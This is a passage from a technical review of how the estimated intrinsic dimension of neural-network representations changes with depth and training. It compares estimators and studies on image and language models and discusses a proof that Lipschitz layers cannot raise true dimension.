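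The profiles looked quite different when plotted against layer number, because a ResNet-152 has many more layers than a VGG-11. Ansuini and colleagues therefore divided each layer's depth by the total depth of its network. On this scale, the profiles of the VGG networks and ResNets nearly coincided. Their rising parts overlapped, and the estimates peaked between 100 and 120, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4. AlexNet was an exception, with a less pronounced rise.

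Each estimate came from samples of 450 images. By the formula for TwoNN's standard error, a single estimate of 110 from a sample of this size would have a standard error of about 5, which is small compared with the height of the hump. The problem is bias. Magai and Ayzenberg tested TwoNN on artificial pictures from an image generator, allowing only a chosen number of inputs to vary. When up to 96 inputs varied, TwoNN gave an estimate of 36.

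More recent studies support the shape of the profile but not its height. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, measured AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with TwoNN, a maximum likelihood estimator and their own method. All three estimates rose and then fell in all four networks. With their own method, the peak came at a relative depth of 0.22 to 0.24 in AlexNet and VGG-16 and 0.43 to 0.47 in the ResNets.

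Their method simulates evenly filled balls of every dimension up to 400, then finds the ball whose points best match those in the layer in the distances between neighbours and the angles between the directions to them. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. If the average angle had to match too, the estimates at the peak were between 17 and 37. If the average angle could differ and only how tightly the angles clustered around it had to match, the estimates for the same activations were between 115 and 248. The choice of version alone can therefore change the height of the hump by more than 100 dimensions, and nothing in the data clearly favours either.

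Huang and colleagues used images from the sets that Ansuini and colleagues had published, and the same kinds of pretrained network. Their study is therefore a good test of the estimators, but not independent evidence about other images. Schulte and Rügamer also reproduced the profiles and found that the estimate rose in ResNet-34 for individual ImageNet categories too.

The pattern also extends beyond convolutional networks to vision transformers, a newer type of image network in which each layer contains several parallel units called attention heads. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the TwoNN estimate for the heads tended to increase in the first half of the network and decrease towards the last layers.

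Some trained networks do not show an early rise. Ansuini and colleagues found none in a small network for handwritten digits, although one appeared when they added random brightness to the pictures. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), deep convolutional networks learned artificial data built from parts by a hierarchy of rules, and the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth. The early rise therefore seems to depend on the data.

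### Medical images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, tested this dependence with four collections of ordinary images and seven of medical scans. They trained six networks, three VGGs and three ResNets, to choose between two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour. Each training set contained 1,750 images in the main experiment. They used the maximum likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours and recorded where each profile peaked, averaging over the six networks:

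| Images | Estimated dimension at the peak | Relative depth of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 39 | 0.65 |
| House numbers | 26 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
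| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

The peak's average depth was 0.57 for the ordinary images and 0.35 for the medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that medical diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract in earlier layers.

The difference is less convincing than it looks from the averages. ImageNet peaks at 0.40, the same as three of the medical collections. Without the prostate scans, whose estimate peaks almost at the start, the medical average is also 0.40. The high average for ordinary images comes mostly from CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, which are tiny pictures that Konz and Mazurowski enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. A small patch of an enlarged picture contains very little detail, which may delay the peak for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

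Their other finding looks stronger. Across the 11 collections, the peak estimate was roughly twice the estimated dimension of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. This fits the difference between the two 2019 studies, where the rise was small for pictures of clothing and large for ImageNet photographs. It also suggests that the height of the hump depends on the images as well as the network.

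The ImageNet peak of 39 is well below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues reported. Konz and Mazurowski used 20 neighbours instead of two, pooled two classes, and trained on far fewer images, any of which could have contributed to the difference. Because they did not measure untrained networks, their results do not show how much of each profile was due to training.

### Classes that a flat boundary can separate

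A classifier's output depends on whether its last layers can separate the classes, and the dimension of a class affects how easy it is to separate. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) based a measure of dimension on this idea in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*.

Suppose each of the $P$ class manifolds in a layer with $N$ units gets a random label, plus or minus. A flat boundary can usually separate the plus classes from the minus classes if there are few classes, but usually can't if there are many. For large layers, the change is abrupt and happens when $P$ reaches $\alpha_c N$, where $\alpha_c$ is the layer's classification capacity.

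The capacity is 2 if every class has shrunk to a single point. If instead each class fills a flat $D$-dimensional space that extends without limit in a random direction, it is

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{D + \tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

A layer of 4,096 units could then separate about 51 classes with 80 dimensions each, about 200 classes with 20 dimensions each, or 8,192 single points.

Real class manifolds are curved and bounded, so Cohen and colleagues needed an equivalent of $D$ for irregular shapes. They based it on the anchor point, the single point at which the best boundary touches a class, if it touches that class at all. An anchor point may be a weighted average of several images. If the other classes move or change their labels, the boundary shifts and the anchor point moves. The effective dimension is the number of directions over which the anchor points spread, and the effective radius is the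 size of this spread relative to the distance between classes.

The effective dimension can exceed the intrinsic dimension, because the anchor points of a curved two-dimensional sheet can spread in more than two directions. Cohen and colleagues showed that the measure still captures what matters for separation. When they replaced each class with a ball of the same effective dimension and radius, the capacity was almost unchanged.

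The analysis of AlexNet used 50 ImageNet classes at a time, with the 100 or so images that scored highest for each class. In the trained network, the effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the effective radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Both changes made the classes easier to separate, but the drop in dimension contributed more.

When Cohen and colleagues gave the same network random weights, the dimension, radius and capacity barely improved from layer to layer. This indicates that training rather than the architecture caused most of the fall in dimension. In another control, they kept the trained weights but assigned the images to classes at random. The dimension then stayed constant through the layers, at about the value for the original classes in the raw pixels, so the trained network had compressed the real classes but not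 random groups of 100 images.

The experiment provides less evidence about the early layers. A hundred images can spread over at most 99 directions, so an effective dimension above 80 is already close to the maximum, and training could raise it only a little further. Cohen and colleagues did find that both the effective dimension and the participation ratio increased in some intermediate layers of trained networks, for ordinary classes as well as for sets of images made by shifting or shearing a single photograph.

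They also found that, within layers, ReLU usually increased the effective dimension and pooling decreased it. Recanatesi and colleagues had similarly found that ReLU multiplied the dimension of its input by about 1.16 ± 0.19, and that the compression came mainly from the weights. With random weights, these operations together have little effect on how separable the classes are, but with trained weights they reduce the dimension overall.

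### Where the studies disagree

The following table includes only comparisons between untrained and trained networks. "Up" and "down" describe the change that training caused in those layers.

| Study and network | Measure | Early layers | Last layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recanatesi and colleagues, clothing network | Local | Slightly up | Down |
| Same network | Global | Up | Down |
| Recanatesi and colleagues, ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Local | Slightly up | Down |
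| Same network | Global | Up | Up |
| Ansuini and colleagues, VGG-16 on ImageNet | TwoNN | Up, most strongly towards the middle | Down |
| Same network | Components for 90% of the variance | Similar profile | Similar profile |
| Ansuini and colleagues, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | TwoNN | Up | Down, but not steadily |
| Doimo, ResNet-152 on ImageNet | GRIDE | Up | Up, then down to about the starting value |
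| Cohen and colleagues, AlexNet on ImageNet | Effective dimension for separation | No clear rise due to training | Down |

All the studies that used nearest-neighbour distances found that local dimension increased in the early layers during training. The results for the last layers are less consistent, although the estimates there are easier to trust. Local dimension in those layers fell in the networks of Recanatesi and colleagues and of Ansuini and colleagues, but in Doimo's ResNet-152 it ended close to its initial value.

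Part of this may be due to how the images were grouped. Ansuini and colleagues measured one category at a time, so their estimate reflects only the variation within a category. Doimo and colleagues pooled 300 categories. Pooling should have little effect where the categories lie far apart, but they overlap in an untrained network, so pooling could affect the estimate more before training than after.

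The linear measures also give different results. The number of principal components had a similar profile with and without training, while the effective dimension of Cohen and colleagues fell only in the trained network. The number of components includes every direction with enough variance, whether or not it affects the boundary between classes. Training could therefore make a class much easier to separate, by shrinking it in the directions that affect the boundary, without changing this profile much.

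The untrained networks also differed more than the trained ones. The starting profile was flat in VGG-16, rose through nearly all the layers of the smaller ResNet when measured locally, and fell in ResNet-152. After training, all three had a hump. Two networks can therefore end up with similar profiles even though training changed their last layers differently. Training has to reduce the estimated dimension of the last layers to produce a hump if it starts high, but little or no reduction is needed if it starts low.

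## Can a layer really add dimensions to its input?

The estimated dimension usually rises through the early layers of a trained image classifier, in some networks to more than 100. If the true intrinsic dimension also rose, these layers would be creating independent directions of variation that their input did not have. In 2023, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* called a true rise impossible for smooth, continuous data and attributed the estimated rise to spurious effects. Schulte and Rügamer presented a proof of this impossibility for neural networks at the AISTATS conference in 2026. The proof rests on a standard result in fractal geometry, so there is little doubt about the mathematics, but its implications for the measurements are less clear.

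### Layers can stretch only so far

A map is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number $L$ such that no two points end up more than $L$ times as far apart as they started:

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

Ordinary layers meet this condition. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is finite if the weights are. Adding a bias moves all the points by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distances between them. ReLU never increases a distance, so its $L$ is 1. For example, activations of 3 and −2 are five apart before ReLU and three apart after it. Pooling, the usual forms of normalisation, and adding a layer's input to its output, as a ResNet does, also have a finite $L$. The limits of successive layers multiply, so layers with limits of 3 and 5 together stretch distances by at most 15. The whole network is therefore Lipschitz,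 whether its weights are random or trained.

Self-attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different words, is a special case because it multiplies parts of the input by one another. A small change can therefore have a much larger effect when the activations are large. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the standard version has no finite $L$ if the activations can be arbitrarily large. If they stay within a fixed distance of the origin, $L$ is finite, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that it grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, since the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. The proof also uses only points very close together, so attention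 is not a serious exception.

Operations with sudden jumps are an exception. Rounding activations to whole numbers puts 0.49 and 0.51 a full unit apart, and does the same to much closer numbers on either side of 0.5. Schulte and Rügamer note that the theorem still applies to a region of inputs on which every layer has a finite limit. They also assume a finished network with fixed weights and no randomness in its calculations.

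### The proof

The proof relies on a strict version of counting points in a ball. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within a distance $r$ of a point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Hidaka and Kashyap (2013), in *On the Estimation of Pointwise Dimension*, illustrate this with a line of length 1 and a square with sides of length 1. A small ball of radius $r$ contains a share $2r$ of the line, or $\pi r^2$ of the square. As $r$ shrinks, the ratio of the logarithm of this share to $\log r$ slowly approaches 1 for the line and 2 for the square. At a radius of 0.01, the ratio is 0.85 for the line and 1.75 for the square, and at a radius of one millionth it is still 0.95 and 1.92.

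Now suppose that a layer with stretching limit $L$ maps $x$ to $y$. Every point within a distance $\rho$ of $x$ ends up within $L\rho$ of $y$. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $y$ therefore contains at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$ did. It may contain more, because the layer can also bring distant points close to $y$. If $\nu$ is the distribution of the data after the layer,

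$$\nu(B(y,L\rho)) \ge \mu(B(x,\rho)).$$

Take the logarithm of both sides and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. This is a negative number once $L\rho$ is below 1, so the inequality changes direction:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho + \log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ falls without limit while $\log L$ stays fixed, so $\log L$ becomes negligible. In the limit, the left side is the dimension at $y$ and the right side is the dimension at $x$, so the dimension after the layer is no higher than before it.

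A continuous map can raise the dimension if there is no limit on how much it stretches distances. Some continuous curves fill an entire square, but they stretch very short distances by factors that grow without bound. A layer can also lower the dimension, for example when ReLU replaces a whole range of negative sums with zero. The dimension is certain to stay the same only if the layer has a limit on both stretching and shrinking, and most layers aren't guaranteed to have both.

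Schulte and Rügamer prove the same result for the Hausdorff dimension, another common definition of dimension, based on covering a set with small pieces. The proof also holds if the images of each class form their own manifold, because it applies to each manifold separately.

The conflict with the measurements is clearest for ReLU, which cannot increase the distance between any two points. Yet Recanatesi and colleagues found that ReLU raised the estimated dimension by about 16 per cent on average. An increase like this from one layer to the next cannot be an increase in true dimension.

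With unlimited data the conflict would disappear, since the nearest-neighbour estimators converge to the pointwise dimension as the neighbours get closer. Neighbours in real samples are much too far apart for this, and in 20 dimensions halving the distance between them takes about a million times as many images. The stretching limit $L$ also still matters at realistic distances. If $L$ is 1,000, then $\log L$ is 6.9, which exactly cancels $\log\rho$ at a distance $\rho$ of 0.001. For $\log L$ to be only 3 per cent of the size of $\log\rho$, $\rho$ would have to be about $10^{-100}$.

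### Text has dimension zero

The strict definition gives an odd result for language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. All possible texts of finite length can be put in a numbered list, and each text produces a single point in a given layer.

Suppose one text makes up a ten-thousandth of the data. Any ball around its point, however small, contains at least that share. As the radius $r$ shrinks, the logarithm of the share never falls below about −9.2, while $\log r$ falls without limit, so their ratio tends to zero. Schulte and Rügamer use this argument to prove that the true dimension is zero in every layer of a language model. Cheng and colleagues obtained estimates on the order of ten.

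By the same reasoning, stored photographs have dimension zero, because only a finite number of images are possible with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey. Schulte and Rügamer reject this extension because the light that a camera records varies continuously. They argue that the finite number of shades is therefore a technical approximation, whereas there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the photographed scenes rather than the files that a network receives. If we take the limit literally, every digital dataset has dimension zero, before and after training, so we can't use this dimension to measure what a network has learned.

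### A strip and a square

The estimate can rise while the true dimension stays the same if it starts out too low. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* gives the example of a surface stretched so far in one direction that it appears one-dimensional.

If 100 points are scattered at random over a flat strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about five units away along the strip and at most one unit away across it. The distances between points therefore depend almost entirely on position along the strip, and TwoNN gives a dimension only a little above 1.

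If a layer divides the long coordinate by 1,000 and leaves the short one alone, the same 100 points fill a square with sides of length 1, and the estimated dimension is about 2. No distance has increased, so this map is Lipschitz with $L=1$.

The change also gives many points different neighbours. Suppose point A is 6 units along the strip and 0.7 across it from a given point, and point B is 9 units along and 0.1 across. On the strip, A is 6.04 units away and B is 9.00. In the square, A is 0.70 units away and B is 0.10, so B is now much closer than A.

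| | Strip, 1,000 by 1 | Square, 1 by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True dimension | 2 | 2 |
| Typical distance to nearest neighbour | 5 | 0.05 |
| TwoNN estimate from 100 points | Slightly above 1 | About 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.00 | 2.00 |

More points would reveal the strip's second dimension. With 25,000 points, the nearest neighbour would be about 0.1 units away, much less than the strip's width, so the estimate would be close to 2. The extra data needed grows rapidly with the number of narrow directions.

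TwoNN depends only on ratios of distances, so multiplying the short side by 1,000 would have the same effect on the estimate as dividing the long side by 1,000. A layer can thus raise the estimate by amplifying faint variations or damping strong ones, without adding new ones. The example does not show that this accounts for the whole rise in real networks.

### What the estimates follow instead

The curves of estimated dimension look alike across many networks, so they presumably reflect something real. To find out what, Schulte and Rügamer gave 10,000 Wikipedia passages to each of three pretrained language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) and recorded every layer's activations at the last position of each passage.

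The number of units could not be the cause, because it was 4,096 throughout. The angles between representations did not change with the estimates either. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

Changes in the distances between neighbours explain the estimates. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. If two neighbours are at distances of 1.0 and 1.2, adding 1 to both lowers their ratio $\mu$ from 1.2 to 1.1, which raises the single-point estimate $1/\ln\mu$ from 5.5 to 10.5. In later layers, the more distant neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

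The distances grew by similar amounts, which changed their ratios. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the activations became larger from layer to layer, and they think this expansion probably drives the growing distances. But a uniform expansion multiplies every distance by the same factor, which leaves the ratios unchanged and so cannot raise the estimate. In convolutional networks, the activations mostly became smaller with depth and the estimates still rose in the early layers, so the overall size of the representation does not explain the rise.

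The entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread evenly over many straight directions, matched the estimates more closely. It rose steeply in the early layers of the language models and fell in the later ones, much as the estimated dimension did. The two curves were also similar in three vision transformers and four convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how the variance is distributed over straight directions. Entropy can rise from layer to layer without contradicting the theorem. In the example above, the exponential of the entropy rises from 1.00 for the strip to 2.00 for the square.

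The evidence for this suggestion is a resemblance between curves in trained networks, and the link may be weaker than it looks. When Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16, the TwoNN profile went from flat to humped, but the number of components needed for 90 per cent of the variance kept much the same profile. That number differs from the entropy, so the two results are compatible, but both quantities measure spread over straight directions. Computing the entropy in trained and untrained copies of the same network would test the link more directly.

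### Dimension at a chosen distance

Users of the estimators can reply that they never meant the dimension in the limit of zero distance. When introducing TwoNN, Facco and colleagues gave the example of a large molecule with $N$ atoms, which can in principle move in $3N$ directions. With unlimited data, a good estimator should return $3N$, but they called this answer "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes". The atoms restrict one another's movement, so the molecule moves appreciably in far fewer directions. Facco and colleagues wanted to count these "soft" directions. Denti and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also treat dimension as something that depends on distance.

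On this view, the strip is one-dimensional when measured at a distance of five units, the square is two-dimensional at 0.05, and both estimates are right. The theorem does not apply to them because it concerns only the limit as distances shrink to zero. Even in pure mathematics, whether the theorem holds depends on the definition of dimension. *Assouad type dimensions and homogeneity of fractals* (2013) covers definitions that compare two scales at once. Under these, bounding how much a map stretches distances does not guarantee that the dimension won't rise.

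I don't think the reply can be dismissed as an after-the-fact excuse, because it was published nine years before the proof.

The estimates can then still describe how points lie at a given distance. Huang and colleagues take a similar position, accepting the theorem and treating the curves as evidence about geometry, not about true dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer propose testing future estimators by checking that the estimate never rises from one layer to the next. The reply also weakens this test, because an estimator that correctly gave 1 for the strip at five units and 2 for the square at 0.05 would fail it. The test suits someone who wants the limit, but not someone who wants to count soft directions.

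The reply does not hold for every interpretation of the statement by Recanatesi and colleagues that early layers generate high-dimensional collections of features. The statement is compatible with the proof if it means that the layers enlarge variations that were already present, but not if it means that they create new independent ones. Their paper also describes local dimension as the limit when the distance goes to zero, which is the case the theorem covers, although the calculation used neighbours at ordinary distances.

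Anyone who relies on the reply also has to say which distance they mean. Most local estimators, as Doimo points out, set the distance only through the number of neighbours. Even if every layer uses two neighbours, the distance relative to the size of the cloud can still differ between layers. In the example, the nearest neighbour is at 0.5 per cent of the strip's length but 5 per cent of the square's side.

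Di Noia and colleagues propose measuring dimension at the largest distance over which the density is constant. This choice is principled, but their method assumes that the dimension is the same everywhere on the surface, which may not hold for a cloud of points with many classes. Choosing the distance separately for each measurement can also distort comparisons. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) lists the number of neighbours selected for each model and checkpoint. If that number changes during training, part of any change in the estimated dimension may come from the selection.

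### How many different words are in the sample

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the distance. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 passages for each, cut off after the noun or preposition. The estimated dimension was higher for nouns in nearly every layer, which might suggest that nouns have richer meanings.

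But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate instead.

The reason is that passages ending in the same word tend to form a cluster. Suppose a sample has $N$ passages and $n$ different final words, each equally common. Every word then has $N/n$ passages. If the estimator uses fewer neighbours than this, they can all come from the same cluster, and the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. If it uses many more, most of the neighbours end in other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. With $k$ neighbours, the switch begins when $N/n = k$, or

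$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

For 10,000 passages, the switch begins at 625 different words with 16 neighbours, 78 with 128 and about 20 with 512. GRIDE compares the distances to the $(k/2)$-th and $k$-th neighbours, so the switch is complete only at twice as many words, when the $(k/2)$-th neighbour also has to come from another cluster.

The original comparison used 128 neighbours, but the data had on average about 230 passages for each preposition and only about four for each noun. The estimate for prepositions therefore mostly described variation between uses of the same word, while the estimate for nouns described variation between different words.

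Osman and colleagues tested the formula with eleven samples of 10,000 passages each. The number of different nouns in a sample ranged from one to 10,000. Below the switch, the estimate fell as the number of nouns increased, and above it the estimate rose before levelling off. The switch came where the formula predicted for all six numbers of neighbours, from 16 to 512. It also appeared with the Levina–Bickel estimator, with other kinds of words and in seven further models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

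The assumption of separate clusters holds less well in the last layers. In the samples with the most different nouns, the share of neighbours with the same final word fell from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4, still far above chance. Samples near the switch showed a sharp second peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the changing mix of neighbours. The broad peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch. The shape of a profile may therefore be more reliable than its height, at least away from the switch.

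### The same layer before and after training

Comparing the same layer before and after training avoids many of these problems. If the inputs, sample size and number of neighbours also stay the same, any change in the estimate beyond chance variation must come from the weights. Uniformly expanding the points would not change the estimate, so if it does change, training must have rearranged the points relative to their neighbours.

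The theorem does not exclude a real rise in this case, because it limits a layer's dimension relative to the layer before it, not relative to the same layer earlier in training. Suppose the images have a true dimension of 20 and an untrained layer reduces this to 15. Training could then raise it back up to at most 20. But this requires the untrained layer to lose dimensions, which is unlikely in a wide early layer, where thousands of units with random weights respond to each image. A rise there more likely means that training has enlarged some existing variations relative to others, as in the change from strip to square.

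The estimated dimension can fall in the last layers for two reasons. A layer can lose dimensions, for example by mapping all the images of a class to one point. It can also squeeze some directions until they no longer affect which points are neighbours, like a square squeezed back into a strip. A later layer could recover the squeezed directions by amplifying them, but it could not recover lost dimensions.

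Training can change which points are neighbours even when the inputs are fixed. In a pooled cloud such as Doimo's, training can separate overlapping classes, and the dimension estimate then shifts from reflecting differences between classes to reflecting differences within them. Measuring each class separately prevents this. For pooled data, one can count how many of each point's neighbours share its class before and after training, and repeat the estimate with several numbers of neighbours.

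## What do the layers do before any training?

Whether training expands or compresses a layer's representation depends on the estimated dimension that the layer had with its random starting weights, and untrained networks do not all start in the same place:

| Untrained network | Measure | Change with depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues | TwoNN, one category at a time | Almost none |
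| Clothing network, Recanatesi and colleagues | Local, one class at a time | Up through the convolutional layers, down through the fully connected ones |
| ResNet for CIFAR-10, Recanatesi and colleagues | Local, one class at a time | Up through nearly all layers |
| ResNet-152, Doimo | GRIDE, 300 categories pooled | Down |

In the clothing network, dimensionality already rose and then fell across the layers before training, so part of the trained profile comes from the architecture. In VGG-16, the rise and fall appeared entirely during training.

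### Are random layers just rotations?

Ansuini and colleagues argue that the profile is flat because the images have a very low dimension to begin with and each random layer effectively performs an orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). This leaves all distances unchanged, so the TwoNN estimate would stay the same from layer to layer.

Random weights approximately preserve the relative distances between images. For two images, the difference between a unit's two weighted sums is a random number whose typical size is proportional to the distance between the images. Averaging the squares of these differences over many units gives almost exactly a fixed multiple of the squared distance. This is a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984. With normally distributed weights, the typical error in a distance is about 1 per cent for 4,096 units and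 about 22 per cent for 10 units.

ReLU changes the distances, however. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, give the known formula for a wide, fully connected random layer. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, the cosine after the layer is approximately

$$\rho_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}.$$

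This is larger than $\rho$ unless the inputs already point the same way, so each layer shrinks the angle between them. Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten.

For inputs of equal length, the formula also gives the effect on distances and on the TwoNN estimate. The values in the table hold if the weights are scaled to keep the average length the same and a point's two nearest neighbours are at nearly the same angle from it.

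| Angle before | Angle after | Change in distance | TwoNN estimate multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 9.8° | −2% | 1.02 |
| 30° | 28.3° | −6% | 1.07 |
| 60° | 52.5° | −12% | 1.17 |
| 90° | 71.4° | −17% | 1.36 |

The estimate rises because the layer shrinks longer distances by a larger factor, which brings the second neighbour's distance closer to the first's. A random layer is nearly a rotation for close neighbours, so the effect vanishes as the neighbours get closer. This is compatible with the proof that a layer cannot raise the true dimension.

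Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, concluded the opposite, that random layers shrink distances most where the angle is small. Angles tend to be smaller between images of the same class than between images of different classes, so they inferred that random networks help to separate classes. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputes this inference, and the table supports the objection. Giryes and colleagues also proved that random networks hardly increase the dimension of their input, eleven years before Schulte and Rügamer's proof. They used a different measure, the average width of the data in a random direction, which grows like $\sqrt{k+\log L}$ for $L$ clusters of dimension $k$.

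VGG-16 consists mostly of convolutional layers, for which the formula can fail. Nachum and colleagues passed 200 random pairs of images from each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet through one random convolutional layer with 100 filters (small grids of weights). The angle between the images in each pair stayed almost the same, even with ReLU. When they used random noise instead of images, the angles shrank as the formula predicts.

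The difference arises because each filter covers a small patch of the image, and most patches of a photograph are nearly one colour. If two greyscale images are both bright at some position, their patches there point in the same direction, so ReLU has no angle to shrink. If either image is black there, the patches add nothing to the similarity before or after the layer. The angle can shrink only where at least one of the two patches contains an edge, and such places are few if the uniform areas are much larger than the filter. Nachum and colleagues proved this for simple black-and-white images.

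This is good evidence that random layers act like rotations, but it covers only one layer and random pairs of images. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and TwoNN uses distances to the nearest neighbours, where a small error can change a high estimate considerably.

Layer width may explain some of the disagreement in the first table. The layers before the output that Ansuini and colleagues measured in VGG-16 had at least 4,096 units. Both networks that Recanatesi and colleagues studied end in layers of 64 and 10 units. These narrow layers distort distances much more, and a layer of 10 units cannot contain a cloud of more than 10 dimensions. The estimate may therefore fall in their fully connected layers because those layers are narrow rather than because they are fully connected. Neither width nor rotation explains why the estimate rose through the random ResNet, or why it fell from 45 to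 18 in ResNet-152.

### Linear dimension in a random network

A layer that preserves distances only approximately can still change the linear dimension. Haiping Huang calculated this change in *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks* (2018) for fully connected random networks with $N$ units in every layer. The networks used tanh, an S-shaped function that limits activations to between −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. Huang's measure, which he calls "intrinsic dimensionality", is the participation ratio.

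We can rewrite his result as

$$\frac{1}{D_{\ell+1}} = \frac{1}{D_\ell} + \frac{\Upsilon}{N},$$

where $D_\ell$ is the participation ratio in layer $\ell$. The number $\Upsilon$ depends on how much the slope of tanh varies from unit to unit. It is 1 if the slope is the same everywhere and larger otherwise, so the participation ratio falls in every layer.

The participation ratio falls because random weights stretch some directions more than others, which makes the variance less even. If 1,000 independent inputs enter a network with 1,000 units per layer and $\Upsilon$ is 1, the participation ratio falls from 1,000 to 500, then 333, then 250. A cloud that starts with a participation ratio of 20 still has 16.7 after ten layers. Huang derived the result for weakly correlated inputs, a condition images don't meet, but it holds approximately for any input if the layers have no tanh. Random weights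 alone therefore have little effect on the participation ratio if it starts far below the number of units.

Huang simulated ten random networks of each width, and the results agreed well with the theory. He also tracked the participation ratio while a deep belief network learned, one layer at a time, to reproduce 60,000 artificial examples. In the single typical run he showed, the ratio rose and then fell to a steady value. The estimate in the late layers of Doimo's ResNet-152 also rose and then fell, but we can't infer the effect of learning to classify from Huang's network because it learned without labels.

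Dimensionality changed differently in other networks. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) covers the last block of a ResNet trained from five sets of random weights. The block's effective dimension increased during learning, slowly at first and then faster. The length of the slow stage depended on the dataset and the starting weights, so the size of the change at an early checkpoint can depend on chance.

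### Together or apart

A random network pulls inputs together or pushes them apart depending on the size of its weights. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked out when each happens using a mean-field theory, which replaces the many individual units of a wide layer with their average behaviour.

They drew each weight at random with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, so that $\sigma_w$ sets the overall scale. If two inputs are very close together, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about

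$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \times \text{the average of } \phi'(h)^2,$$

where $\phi'(h)$ is the slope of the unit's fixed function at its current weighted sum. If $\chi$ is 0.8, ten layers shrink the distance to a third. If it is 1.2, they multiply it by 2.5. Poole and colleagues call the two cases ordered and chaotic.

In the ordered case, all inputs end up at nearly the same point. In the chaotic case, even very similar inputs separate until every pair is about equally far apart. TwoNN would then give a high estimate of the dimension, because each point's first and second nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance.

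Poole and colleagues passed a circle through random tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. With large weights, the circle became a tangled curve whose variance was spread more evenly over many directions. Its linear dimension went up, but its intrinsic dimension stayed at 1 because it was still a curve.

This result is consistent with Huang's, because he used a weight variance of $0.8/N$. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so $\chi$ was at most 0.8 and his networks were in the ordered case. His inputs also varied in nearly as many directions as there were units, which left little room for the dimension to rise, whereas a circle varies in only two. A random network can therefore raise or lower the linear dimension, depending on its weights and its input.

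For ReLU, the slope is 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest, so $\chi$ is $\sigma_w^2/2$. A common initialization rule for ReLU networks sets $\sigma_w^2$ to 2, which puts them on the boundary between the two cases. Inputs still converge there, but slowly, as the cosines of 0.74 after five layers and 0.87 after ten showed.

Training can also make the weights larger, which could move a network towards the chaotic case and raise the estimated dimension without the network having learned any particular features. One way to check is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer and estimate the dimension again. Shuffling keeps the size of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so any rise that remains does not depend on that arrangement.

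### Collapse in very deep networks

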